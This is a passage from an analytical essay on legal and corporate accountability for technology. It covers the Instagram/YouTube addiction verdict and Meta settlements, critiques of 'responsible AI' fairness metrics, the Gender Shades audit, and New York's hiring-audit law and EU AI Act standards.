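The companies' main defence was that something else had caused Kaley's problems. Her medical records described abuse at home, her father had left when she was three, and none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube added that it was more like television than social media. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that YouTube's data showed she had averaged about a minute a day on YouTube Shorts, the part of the site with infinite scroll. The companies also argued that no scientific proof connects social media with mental illness, and there is no agreed definition of social media addiction.

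Kaley's lawyers replied that they did not have to exclude other causes. According to an attorney analysis published by Thomson Reuters (2026), a negligent party can be liable if it was a substantial factor in the harm, even if it was not the only cause. Larsen could similarly claim for what the steering shaft added to his injuries. A troubled child might even be more vulnerable to a feature that makes an app hard to put down.

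This answers the claim that her family was the real cause, but it doesn't prove how much the apps added. After a car accident, engineers can examine where the steering shaft hit someone and crash another car to compare, but nobody can rerun Kaley's childhood without autoplay. The jury had to rely on her testimony, an expert's opinion that such features can cause this kind of harm, and documents showing that the companies worked hard to hold children's attention. The documents are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but weaker evidence of what happened to her. YouTube's figure for Shorts is a fair point about infinite scroll, but not about autoplay, which Kaley said had contributed to her addiction.

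The jurors could divide responsibility only between Meta and YouTube on the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*, and the shares had to add up to 100%. The form had no line for her family, TikTok or Snap, so the 70–30 split is not a finding about where her illness came from.

The claim about warnings raised a similar problem. Kaley had never read Instagram's terms of service, so Meta argued that a warning would have changed nothing. Her side's expert proposed large warnings that would have been hard to miss. Her mother, who first heard of the dangers on *60 Minutes*, testified that she would never have given Kaley a phone if she had known about them earlier. That is plausible, but parents say this after the harm is done, and a jury can only judge whether to believe them.

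### Can anyone separate the feed from the posts?

Mike Masnick, editor of the technology site Techdirt, thinks the distinction between design and content is false. In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine an Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay, recommendations and notifications, but on which every post is a video of paint drying. Nobody would become addicted or sue, he argues. He concludes that the features do harm only because of the posts they deliver, and Section 230 protects platforms from liability for those posts. Eric Goldman, whom Masnick quotes, calls the distinction "illusory" because a platform's decisions about how to present posts are a publisher's decisions.

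The example shows that the posts are a necessary part of the cause, but the features could be necessary too. A solid steering shaft is harmless in a car that never crashes, but the Eighth Circuit still let Larsen sue over one. Researchers could test what infinite scroll contributes by keeping the posts the same and making the feed stop after, say, 20 posts until the user asks for more. If people then put down their phones earlier and feel better, the endless feed was part of the cause.

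Yet the comparison with cars is limited, because the First Amendment and Section 230 protect the publication of posts, while no law protects crashing. These protections matter most for recommendations, because making recommendations safer usually means showing people different posts. A company can add a stopping point to a feed without changing which posts anyone may see. The protections matter least for the beauty filters, which, like the speed filter, are the company's own tool and can affect how a girl sees her face before she posts anything.

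The R Street Institute's *What K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms Means for Liability and Free Speech* proposes that courts draw a similar line for chatbots, between complaints about a defective mechanism that creates a foreseeable risk by itself and complaints that are really about what the chatbot said. The judge in *Garcia* tried to draw this line for age checks and sexual conversations. It works for clear cases, but judges will disagree about the ones in between.

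Jurors may also find the distinction between design and content hard to apply. Kuhl told them repeatedly to disregard the content of what Kaley had seen, but one of Kaley's complaints was that she had constantly compared herself with other people, which she could not have done without seeing their photos. The twelve jurors probably could not all ignore those photos while deciding how the feed had affected her.

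Masnick's larger worry is that design lawsuits could suppress lawful speech. Every website has to decide how to display users' posts, even if it only puts the newest first, so a lawyer could describe almost any complaint about posts as a complaint about design. Section 230 helps a small forum mainly because it can end a lawsuit early. Meta can afford a trial of several weeks and an appeal, but a volunteer who runs a message board for people with eating disorders probably can't. The volunteer might delete lawful posts or close the board to avoid being sued.

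No one has yet measured whether the verdicts have had this effect. The danger would be smaller if courts required plaintiffs to identify a specific feature and present evidence that the company knew it was harming people, as Kaley's lawyers did. The operator of a forum that lists its newest posts first is unlikely to have written a memo about winning over tweens. But this requirement would only protect defendants who can afford to litigate until a judge reviews the evidence.

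### What the verdict can establish while it is under appeal

Meta and Google asked Kuhl to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and she refused on 9 June 2026. She found substantial evidence that Kaley was "harmed by the design features of Instagram, regardless of any of the content". She also upheld the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta filed a notice of appeal on 7 July and YouTube did so on 13 July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. The appeals are still pending.

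*K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, an article on the corporate law blog The Race to the Bottom, predicts that the appeals will depend on the line between design and content and on the evidence of causation. Goldman thinks the companies have strong grounds for appeal. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the verdicts "might be reduced or wiped away entirely" (*Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech*, 2026).

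Even if the verdict survives appeal, it decides only one woman's case. It doesn't establish scientifically that social media makes teenagers depressed, and other juries don't have to follow it. It also doesn't identify the feature at fault, because the jurors only had to say whether Meta was negligent in "the design or operation of Instagram". Babcock complained that engineers can't learn from verdicts where to put a fuel tank, and Instagram's engineers can't learn from this one which feature to change. This could also complicate the appeal, because if the higher court decides that Section 230 protects recommendations but not autoplay, it won't be able to tell which of them persuaded the jury.

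A reversal would be just as limited. If the judges hold that Section 230 bars the case, they will decide who can sue over these features but not whether the features are safe. The internal documents will also remain public, so other plaintiffs can use them.

The verdict has affected what companies do in the meantime. A second Los Angeles trial, over claims by two teenagers, was due to start in November 2026. Meta settled during jury selection, and Snap settled two days before opening statements (Kitson, 2026, *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta*). The settlements presumably gave the teenagers money sooner than a trial would have, but they mean that no second Los Angeles jury has tested the theory.

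### New Mexico and the claim that Meta lied

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a jury in Santa Fe found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer protection law and ordered it to pay the state $375 million. The state, whose investigators had gone undercover on Meta's apps, had argued that the company misled people about how safe the apps were while predators used them to find children. In August a judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million into a fund for teenagers' mental health and to change how its apps work, according to KSL's *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico*.

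Plaintiffs can also get past Section 230 by challenging what a company has told the public, and the first phase of the case depended heavily on Meta's public statements. Such claims, like the one eight states have brought against OpenAI, avoid the dispute over feeds and posts. They can also lead to much larger awards. In October a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion in a separate case, after a jury found that it had deceived Facebook users about privacy and content moderation, according to the Associated Press's *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

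### The states' settlement with Meta

Most of the other states had sued over both design and deception. Their first trial began in Oakland on 18 August 2026 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. A federal judge approved the deal soon afterwards. The states value it at up to $17.1 billion and Meta at about $18 billion, perhaps because only Meta's list of participants includes Texas. The payments run over ten years, so even the larger figure averages less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue per year. Florida's attorney general called the payments "peanuts" and refused to join.

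The terms published in California Attorney General's office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) and by Meta (2026) correspond closely to the features that plaintiffs had blamed:

| Feature | What changes for users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Endless feed | A two-hour daily limit and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use |
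| Autoplay | Teenagers can turn it off, and parents can insist on it |
| Notifications | Muted during school hours, except for direct messages and safety alerts |
| Recommendations | The choice of a feed that isn't personalised |
| Like counts | Hidden |
| Beauty filters | No cosmetic surgery or extreme make-up filters |

Meta could promise so many changes at once because most of these defects are already known and fixing them required inventing almost nothing. The exception is working out which users are under 18, which matters because the limits don't protect a child whom Meta takes for an adult. The settlement also leaves the endless feed in place, and autoplay stays on unless someone turns it off.

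Meta will pay about 30% of the money only if YouTube and TikTok also contribute money and adopt a one-hour limit, a night-time block and age checks. Meta argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app move to another. The argument is reasonable, and car makers had a similar worry about air bag warnings, but the condition also lets Meta keep about $5.3 billion if its rivals refuse.

Because Meta settled, it explained less than it would have at a full trial, and Zuckerberg no longer had to testify in Oakland as planned. But an independent auditor will check Meta's compliance every year for five years and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general, so the company will have to answer for its future conduct to officials who can go back to court.

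Jackson (2026) reports in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that some critics object that the states obtained terms a court could not constitutionally have ordered. Masnick's concern about speech has some merit here, because a time limit restricts how long a 17-year-old can read lawful posts, even if a parent can remove the limit.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, had the opposite complaint. He told Newsday (2026) that the agreement lets Meta define harm, and compared the time limit to allowing children two hours of alcohol or cigarettes a day. He worried about the material the apps would still deliver in those two hours. Kaley's lawyers had to leave such material out of their case to get it past Section 230.

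## Did "responsible AI" narrow the questions asked of companies?

Arturo Béjar objected that Meta's settlement with the states lets the company define harm. AI companies have been defining harm for about a decade through the principles, metrics, tools and internal teams they call "responsible AI". Critics say these let people ask whether a system treats two groups alike, but not whether the company should be selling it.

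### How discrimination became "bias"

American law can treat a hiring test as discriminatory even if the employer didn't mean to discriminate. To find such tests, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles workplace discrimination, compares groups' pass rates. It looks more closely if one group's rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. If a résumé screener passes 30% of men and 20% of women, the women's rate is 67% of the men's, which is below the 80% threshold.

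In court, that number is only the first step. The employer may show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. The applicant may reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that would have excluded fewer women. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, describe how computer scientists turned the 80% guideline into a formula that omits these later steps. An engineer can calculate the ratio without knowing anything about the job, and New York City now makes some employers publish it.

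Researchers call such formulas fairness metrics. They can contradict each other, as they did in the dispute over Northpointe's scores for how likely defendants are to reoffend. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who stayed out of trouble had received high scores more often than white ones. Northpointe replied that its scores were equally accurate for both groups. Invented figures show how both sides can be right:

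| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Arrested again | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk and arrested again | 300 | 120 |
| Share of high-risk labels that proved right | 60% | 60% |
| Share of people not arrested again who had the label | 40% (200 of 500) | 10% (80 of 800) |

As Northpointe argued, a high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups. But ProPublica objected that people in group A who are not rearrested are four times as likely to get the label as those in the other group. The tool also labels as high-risk 60% of the people in each group who are rearrested. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates, only a perfect tool could equalise all three figures.

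Selbst and colleagues argue that which figure matters most depends on the setting, and mathematics can't settle it. An employer who wrongly lets a résumé through wastes an hour on an interview, but wrongly labeling someone high-risk can keep them in jail.

The figures also don't show why the police arrest more people in group A. If they patrol its neighbourhoods more heavily, the data record police behaviour as well as crime. Zajko (2020), in *Conservative AI and social inequality*, observes that debates about AI bias cover problems that sociologists of inequality have long studied in more specific terms. The word "bias" suggests a departure from a correct answer, but a program could predict arrests perfectly and still pass an existing inequality on to the courts.

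### Principles and toolkits

Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI, a body for discussing good practice, in 2016. Most of their own programmes followed in 2018. Microsoft published ethical principles in January, with fairness listed first. Facebook announced a tool for finding bias in May, Google published "responsible practices" in June, and IBM released a toolkit called AI Fairness 360 in September. That same year, the press revealed Google's work on military drones and Amazon's sales of face recognition to the police.

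Governments, universities and professional societies wrote principles too. Tech Policy Press' *Contemplating the "Uselessness" of AI Ethics* reports that the media scholar Luke Munn pointed to more than 80 such lists, most of them vague and many with no means of enforcement.

### Should the system exist at all?

In a 2018 essay, Helen Nissenbaum, who had described the four barriers to accountability in 1996, and the legal scholar Julia Powles argued that the effort to "solve" bias diverts attention from whether a system should exist. A company that makes face recognition work equally well on everyone has also built a better tool for surveillance.

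Other critics doubted that some systems worked well enough to be worth correcting. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who used the term "AI snake oil" for software that is said to predict job performance or reoffending. Fairness metrics alone would not reveal that such a product doesn't work. For example, a screening tool that chose applicants by coin toss would pass men and women at the same rate and so meet the 80% guideline.

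Powles and Nissenbaum offered an argument and examples, not measurements. They showed that a bias test leaves the larger question open, as any test does. They did not show that the people who worked on bias would otherwise have asked the larger question, or that the public can't attend to both bias and that question. The history of face recognition is a better test of those claims.

### Ethics as lobbying

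Rodrigo Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate student in an AI ethics group at the MIT Media Lab. In The Intercept's *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019), Ochigame accused technology companies of promoting "ethical AI" to avoid binding restrictions. The article sets out three policies that a government could adopt towards a technology such as face recognition:

- no law, only voluntary principles;
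- a law that requires technical adjustments, such as tests for bias;
- a law that restricts or bans its use.

Ochigame argued that companies accept either no regulation or mild regulation, but oppose strict regulation. The largest may even prefer a mild law to none, because they can best afford the staff to comply with it.

Much of the evidence concerns the Partnership on AI. In 2018 it drafted a statement on a California law that would abolish cash bail and expand the use of risk scores to decide whom to jail before trial. One of Ochigame's colleagues complained that the draft lent support to risk scores by treating their faults as a technical problem that better data could fix. The Media Lab's director, Joichi Ito, wrote privately that the Partnership watered down objections to such scores.

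These emails show that critics inside the Partnership felt ignored, but are weaker evidence of what the companies intended. None of the large member companies sold risk scores for pretrial decisions, so they had little money at stake in California. The final statement also recorded that many experts thought nobody should be detained on a score alone.

Ochigame's example of face recognition is stronger. In 2019 San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville passed bans, while Microsoft lobbied, most notably in Washington state, for less restrictive laws that would require tests for bias. Microsoft may have sincerely thought this was the better policy, but it also let the company keep selling the technology.

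The article also shows how much academic work the industry paid for, though this funding did not always produce agreement. Google, Facebook and Microsoft sponsored the main conference on fairness in computing, which published both the paper by Selbst and colleagues and an audit that embarrassed Microsoft and IBM. According to The Intercept, the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork said that Microsoft managers had encouraged her early research on fairness because they wanted an advertising system "free of regulatory problems". The law gave Microsoft a reason to pay for the engineering, much as copyright law did at YouTube.

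### What seven ethics statements left out

In *Better, Nicer, Clearer, Fairer*, Greene, Hoffmann and Stark examined seven public statements on AI ethics from December 2015 to May 2018. The statements came from organizations including OpenAI, the Partnership on AI, human rights groups, and Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras. One researcher marked recurring themes, and the other two reviewed them.

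They found that the statements treated ethics as a design matter for experts. Technical specialists would find and fix the problems, with some help from lawyers, while the public would mostly receive information. No statement proposed to examine business decisions as closely as design decisions. None offered "not building" as a real alternative. The Toronto Declaration, which human rights groups drafted, came closest, suggesting that companies "should consider not deploying" a system if they could not reduce its risks enough.

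This is good evidence of how the statements framed ethics, since the texts are public and anyone can check the reading. But seven documents are a small sample, and a statement doesn't determine what a company does. In June 2018, just after the sample ended, Google published principles that listed uses it would not pursue, including weapons. Axon's ethics board had no veto, but in 2019 the company took its advice and kept face recognition off body cameras.

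Neither limit lasted. Google dropped its list in February 2025, and in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Companies did sometimes ask whether to build something, but they could change their answer without consulting anyone.

### Five ways to lose sight of the courtroom

Selbst and colleagues make a more technical criticism. Programmers simplify a problem by ignoring whatever lies outside the system they are building. For fairness, they argue, this is a mistake, because fairness is a property of a court or a workplace and not of the software inside it. They describe five "traps", most of which they illustrate with software that advises judges on bail:

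- **Framing.** The designers leave out the people who use the software. Suppose it recommends jail for 20% of black and 20% of white defendants. If judges overrule half of these recommendations for white defendants but only a quarter for black ones, they jail 10% and 15%. The software met its target, but the court did not.
- **Portability.** The designers move a "fair" tool to another setting, such as from hiring to bail, or from one county's courts to another's, where different errors matter.
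- **Formalism.** The designers choose one formula for fairness, although people disagree about what fairness means and settle such disagreements through politics and law.
- **Ripple effects.** A score changes the people who see it. A judge who sees a number for dangerousness may give it more weight than rehabilitation, which has no number.
- **Solutionism.** The designers start with software and never consider that the court might do better without any.

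The argument is conceptual, although it draws on studies of how judges use such scores. The paper does not count how often researchers fall into the traps, and it acknowledges that many researchers know the limits of their formulas. Designers cannot model everything about a court, so the paper suggests that they include at least one social element, such as an institution or a possible human action, along with the software.

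Treating fairness as a property of the whole court, rather than just the vendor's system, may not make the vendor more accountable. The vendor and the judges can each blame the other for an unfair result, so someone still has to decide what duties each has to the defendant.

### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three programs that guess from a photograph whether someone is a man or a woman. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, sold these programs to developers. None of the companies had reported how well its program did on existing benchmarks.

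Those benchmarks could have hidden the problem anyway. In one, about 80% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women, so a program could have misclassified all of those women and still scored over 95%.

Buolamwini and Gebru therefore made their own benchmark from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist gave the definitive ratings of skin type. They ran the programs in April and May 2017, and the companies' later versions went through the same test in August 2018. The table shows the share of people each program misclassified.

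| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 2017 | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Lighter-skinned women, 2017 | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Darker-skinned men, 2017 | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Darker-skinned women, 2017 | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned women, 2018 | 1.5% | 4.1% | 17.0% |

The European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones, which might have explained the gap. To check, Buolamwini and Gebru looked at the South African portraits alone, which varied widely in skin type but little in quality. The pattern remained, and every person Microsoft's program misclassified in this group was a darker-skinned woman.

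The 2018 figures come from *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), which found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months of the audit. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had left out. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller company, misclassified 22.5%.

Amazon and Kairos are not a reliable control group, because nobody had tested them in 2017 and they may have been improving too. The other three companies also knew which benchmark they had done badly on and could have tuned their programs to it. As Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, points out, the follow-up does not prove that the audit caused the companies to respond. Given the timing, publicity probably still helped. The companies clearly could reduce the errors, and they did so within months,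 which suggests that the fault had been a known defect.

The audit made these companies somewhat more accountable. Two researchers could collect the evidence without seeing internal emails, much as Larsen could compare steering shafts. The researchers named the companies, reported a number for each, and left them to explain it to customers and the press. But nobody could fine the companies, and people whom the programs had misclassified received nothing.

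### What accuracy left untouched

Gender Shades measured whether a program could guess someone's gender. Police mostly use face recognition for a different task, matching a face to a name, and a program can be good at one and bad at the other. Even if a program did both perfectly, a city would still have to decide whether its police should scan the crowd at a protest.

Some black writers objected to the companies' response for this reason. When Microsoft announced that it had improved its software for darker skin, the sociologist Alondra Nelson warned against confusing inclusion in surveillance with justice. The technologist Nabil Hassein had already asked who would benefit if machines could reliably identify black people. Greene and colleagues use the exchange to show that Microsoft understood "inclusion" as repairing a faulty product, while Hassein and Nelson saw the repaired product as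 a threat to communities that the police already watched closely.

Powles and Nissenbaum were therefore right about the metric, but it doesn't seem to have distracted the public. The four cities passed their bans the year after the audit, and San Francisco's ordinance cited racial injustice as well as surveillance. In June 2020, during the protests over George Floyd's murder, IBM gave up general-purpose face recognition, and Amazon and Microsoft said they would not sell it to American police for the time being. The evidence of racial errors probably helped people who wanted to stop the technology altogether.

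However, campaigners who oppose face recognition because it makes mistakes lose much of their case when it stops making them. The 2020 pauses were also the companies' own decisions, and police could still buy from other suppliers.

### Who inside a company can refuse?

Responsible AI programmes assume that someone in the company will ask hard questions and have the power to act on the answers. David Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for a study published in 2023, and many thought these questions were not theirs to answer. Modern software consists of modules that different people build and reuse. An engineer who supplied one module tended to think that whoever turned it into a product should consider the harm, while someone later in the process could hold the supplier responsible. This is Nissenbaum's problem of many hands, but the division of labour also shaped what engineers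 thought their job was.

Ruster's research review, *Responsible AI Practices*, lists modular work as one of four common barriers, along with the belief that technology is neutral, a lack of power to act, and the organisation's culture. Ruster argues that purely technical methods can't deal with all four. For example, a toolkit that helps an engineer adjust a model doesn't give the engineer the authority to stop a launch.

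Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed about 22 hours of meetings at one company and interviewed its staff for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). A committed governance team offered templates, training and coaching, which the company's data scientists mostly ignored. One team filled in the forms after finishing its work, solely to show clients that it had complied. A data scientist who was asked about possible concerns replied at once that the project had none. The researchers suspect that staff had learned from news coverage to associate AI harm with race and gender, and so felt excused if their projects involved neither.

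They then tried to change this by showing each participant invented stories about harms from the participant's own project. In one story, maintenance software delays repairs to a lift because few people use it, trapping the disabled employee who depends on it. Among 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent ten times as long identifying harms as those who read more ordinary ones. This suggests that some of the indifference can be reduced. But the study measured reflection, not whether anyone changed a product, and data scientists who worry about harms may still be under pressure from managers to meet deadlines.

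Nahar and colleagues cite a large body of research in which leaders resisted employees who pressed for more responsible technology. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, summarise one study in which the staff in charge of ethics turned it into a process to manage, and another in which practitioners felt that more powerful institutions had taken responsibility away from them.

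Employers can also remove the people who ask these questions. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, a leader of Google's ethical AI team, left the company after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Two months later Google fired the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, saying she had broken its code of conduct. In 2023 Microsoft laid off its ethics and society team but kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which set company policy.

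These events show why an internal team is a poor forum in Bovens's sense. It can question a product manager, but the executives it most needs to question can close it down. The events don't prove that the companies' products became more dangerous.

### From "ethics" to "safety"

Wilfley and colleagues counted words in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. Only 16 articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word. In 2024, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times, "risk" 386 times and "ethics" seven times, including at least once in a new executive's former job title. A larger share of OpenAI's research papers, 17.2%, mentioned ethics.

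The paper concludes that OpenAI absorbed ethics into safety at the expense of concerns about justice, and calls the result ethics-washing. The word counts support the claim about safety better than the claim about justice, because an article can discuss discrimination without using the word "ethics". Some counts also reflect technical meanings. "Policy" peaked in 2017 because in reinforcement learning it means the rule by which a program chooses its next action. The study covers only OpenAI and does not compare what the company said with what it did.

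The word "safe" may be at least as useful as "ethical" for holding companies responsible. Nader used safety to argue for a federal car regulator, and lawyers can draw on more than a century of cases about unsafe products. The eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 are relying on its assurances that its products were safe. It would have been harder for them to prove that the company had falsely called itself ethical.

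*Safety Theater in Anthropomorphic AI* (Maeda and Buening, 2026) contrasts two narratives about chatbots that behave like people. In the "safety" narrative, a user's unhealthy attachment to a chatbot is a malfunction or the user's own error, and the company responds with technical improvements and disclosures. In the "accountability" narrative, the attachment results from how the company makes money, since a humanlike chatbot keeps people talking, and the remedy is outside oversight that limits the company's incentive to exploit users.

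Maeda and Buening also argue that safety work may make matters worse. A company that trains its chatbot to be kind and supportive may strengthen the attachment that causes the harm, a risk they call "harm creep" because it grows with use. This mechanism is plausible and resembles the argument over autoplay, but it remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by giving similar users warmer and cooler versions of the same chatbot and comparing them after some months. Maeda and Buening still support safety work, and their own solution combines better safety measures with outside monitoring.

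### What internal work has prevented

The best defence of responsible AI is that it has prevented some harm. This is hard to prove because prevented harms have no victims to count and companies rarely disclose the products they cancel. Google's alleged refusal to release LaMDA, for example, came up in *Garcia* only because someone had sued over a different chatbot.

The results of Gender Shades are part of the defence. Outsiders found the errors, but engineers at the three companies had to correct them, and Microsoft's later program misclassified 19 fewer of every 100 darker-skinned women. In June 2022 Microsoft went further and announced it would withdraw the features that guessed people's gender, age and emotions, citing its own responsible AI standard. Its program had been over 98% accurate for darker-skinned women four years earlier, so inaccuracy can hardly have been the only reason,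 and someone in the company must have asked whether to guess people's gender at all.

A toolkit can also raise that question early. In *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025) criticise most ethics toolkits for treating ethics as a technical problem, and note that practitioners seldom use them. Their own toolkit helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act. They say the Act takes the building of AI systems for granted, but a team using the toolkit starts by defining the problem and showing why AI would solve it better than the alternatives. The team still judges its own answer, and has an obvious interest in concluding that AI is the better option.

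Twitter's internal team reached the opposite answer in 2021. Users had complained that the site's photo-cropping software seemed to prefer white faces. The team found a small preference, of about four percentage points for white people and eight for women. It concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, rather than recommending a better algorithm, and Twitter stopped cropping most pictures automatically. In November 2022, a week after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter dismissed nearly the whole team.

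## When does passing a technical test replace legal responsibility?

Twitter could dismiss its ethics team because no law required the company to have one. Legislators have begun to require or reward some of the work such teams did. Some employers in New York City must publish an audit of their hiring software, and a company in Texas can avoid a penalty if its own review uncovers the violation. Rules like these give firms a reason to test their systems. But if a company passes a narrow test, a judge or regulator may take the result as the answer to a much broader question, such as whether the company discriminated.

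### How a complaints procedure became a defence

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist and law professor at Berkeley, studied how this happened in American employment law. She described a process with roughly five steps:

1. Congress passes a vague law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination at work but does not define it, so employers can't be sure what they must do.
2. Employers create something visible to show that they comply, such as a written policy, a complaints procedure or formal evaluations. Personnel managers recommend these to one another, and they spread.
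3. Inside the company, the procedure comes to stand for the law. A manager may treat a complaint of discrimination as a clash of personalities and close the file once the two people are civil again.
4. Employees who trust the procedure don't sue. If someone does, the employer's lawyers present the procedure as evidence of good faith.
5. Judges have seen the same procedures at every respectable employer. They infer from them that this employer did not discriminate, without asking whether the procedures work.

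Edelman called this "legal endogeneity", because the organisations a law is meant to govern end up supplying much of its meaning. In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues looked for it in about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999, and found that judges deferred to employers' procedures more often over time. Using the same opinions, Krieger, Best and Edelman later found that employers were much more likely to win when judges relied on such procedures uncritically. The pattern was especially strong in opinions by liberal judges, so sympathy for business is unlikely to explain it.

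These findings are correlations. A judge who has already decided for the employer may cite its complaints office to support the decision, and an employer with a good complaints office may really discriminate less. But since 1998 the Supreme Court has formally allowed employers to use their procedures as part of a defense against some claims of harassment by a supervisor. The employer must show that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use its procedures. A sham procedure should fail that test, but Edelman worried that judges would accept the existence of a policy as proof of reasonable care.

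### What New York City's audit computes

New York City's Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to help decide whom to hire or promote must have an independent auditor test it every year for race and sex bias, and must post the results. If the software gives scores, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group, which is the share of the group that scored above the median divided by the highest group's share.

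Suppose an auditor tests the résumé screener that marks down older applicants, using the scores of 1,000 people:

| | Applicants | Above the median | Share | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 600 | 312 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 188 | 47% | 0.90 |
| Under 40 | 500 | 400 | 80% | 1.00 |
| 40 and over | 500 | 100 | 20% | 0.25 |

The women's ratio is 47 ÷ 52, or 0.90, which is above the 80% guideline. The last two rows are alarming, but the auditor doesn't have to calculate them because the law covers race and sex but not age. An employer could therefore publish a clean audit of software that rejects most older applicants.

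Local Law 144 doesn't set a pass mark for audits. An employer whose audit shows an impact ratio of 0.25 for women has complied once it posts the figure and notifies applicants, and it can keep using the software. Federal and state discrimination law still applies, however, so a rejected applicant could use the posted figure in a lawsuit.

### Who decides whether the New York law applies?

The law covers software only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two employers can therefore use identical software while only one needs an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its use of the software, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

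For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for the required documents as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, they and the researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices telling applicants about the software. The missing documents don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such software and others may have decided that the law doesn't cover what they use. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the law required one.

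The audits that employers did post looked very good, with only nine of their 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Yet in a companion study, people in the auditing industry said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, would fall below 0.8. Some said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it.

That decision can make financial sense. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation, while a discrimination case can cost far more. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client with bad results to risk the fine. The companies whose face analysis programs did badly in *Gender Shades* could not keep the results private, because they had not commissioned the audit.

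The city's own checks made little difference. The city relied on complaints to find violations, but applicants rarely know enough to complain. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) says the Comptroller criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the city's compliance reviews. According to AI Audits USA's *Local Law 144 statistics*, the city found one problem among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems among the same companies. The city has promised to look for violations more actively.

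The employers Edelman described adopted procedures eagerly because the procedures helped them in court. In New York, a bias audit doesn't protect employers in this way and may give claimants evidence, so many employers have good reason to avoid one. Illinois took a more direct approach. Since January 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice that they use it (Cunningham and Witt, 2026).

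### European standards that come with a presumption

The European Union's AI Act classifies software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Among other duties, the software's makers must examine their training data for bias and achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. An engineer can't test for "appropriate", so in 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to turn the Act's duties into technical standards. Both organisations are private bodies made up of national standards organisations, and industry experts do much of the drafting.

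Once the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a system meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Makers of hiring software generally check their own compliance, without an outside inspector. A vendor can therefore follow a standard that people from its own industry helped to write, declare that it has done so, and be presumed to meet those requirements unless someone shows otherwise.

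The judges Edelman studied drew this inference by habit, whereas the AI Act requires regulators to start from it. The Act also limits this presumption. The Commission can refuse to endorse a standard, and in some circumstances can write its own specifications. A national regulator can rebut the presumption with evidence, and can order changes to a system that meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers people's safety or rights. A maker that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Meeting a standard also wouldn't defeat an injured person's claim under the EU's new liability directive.

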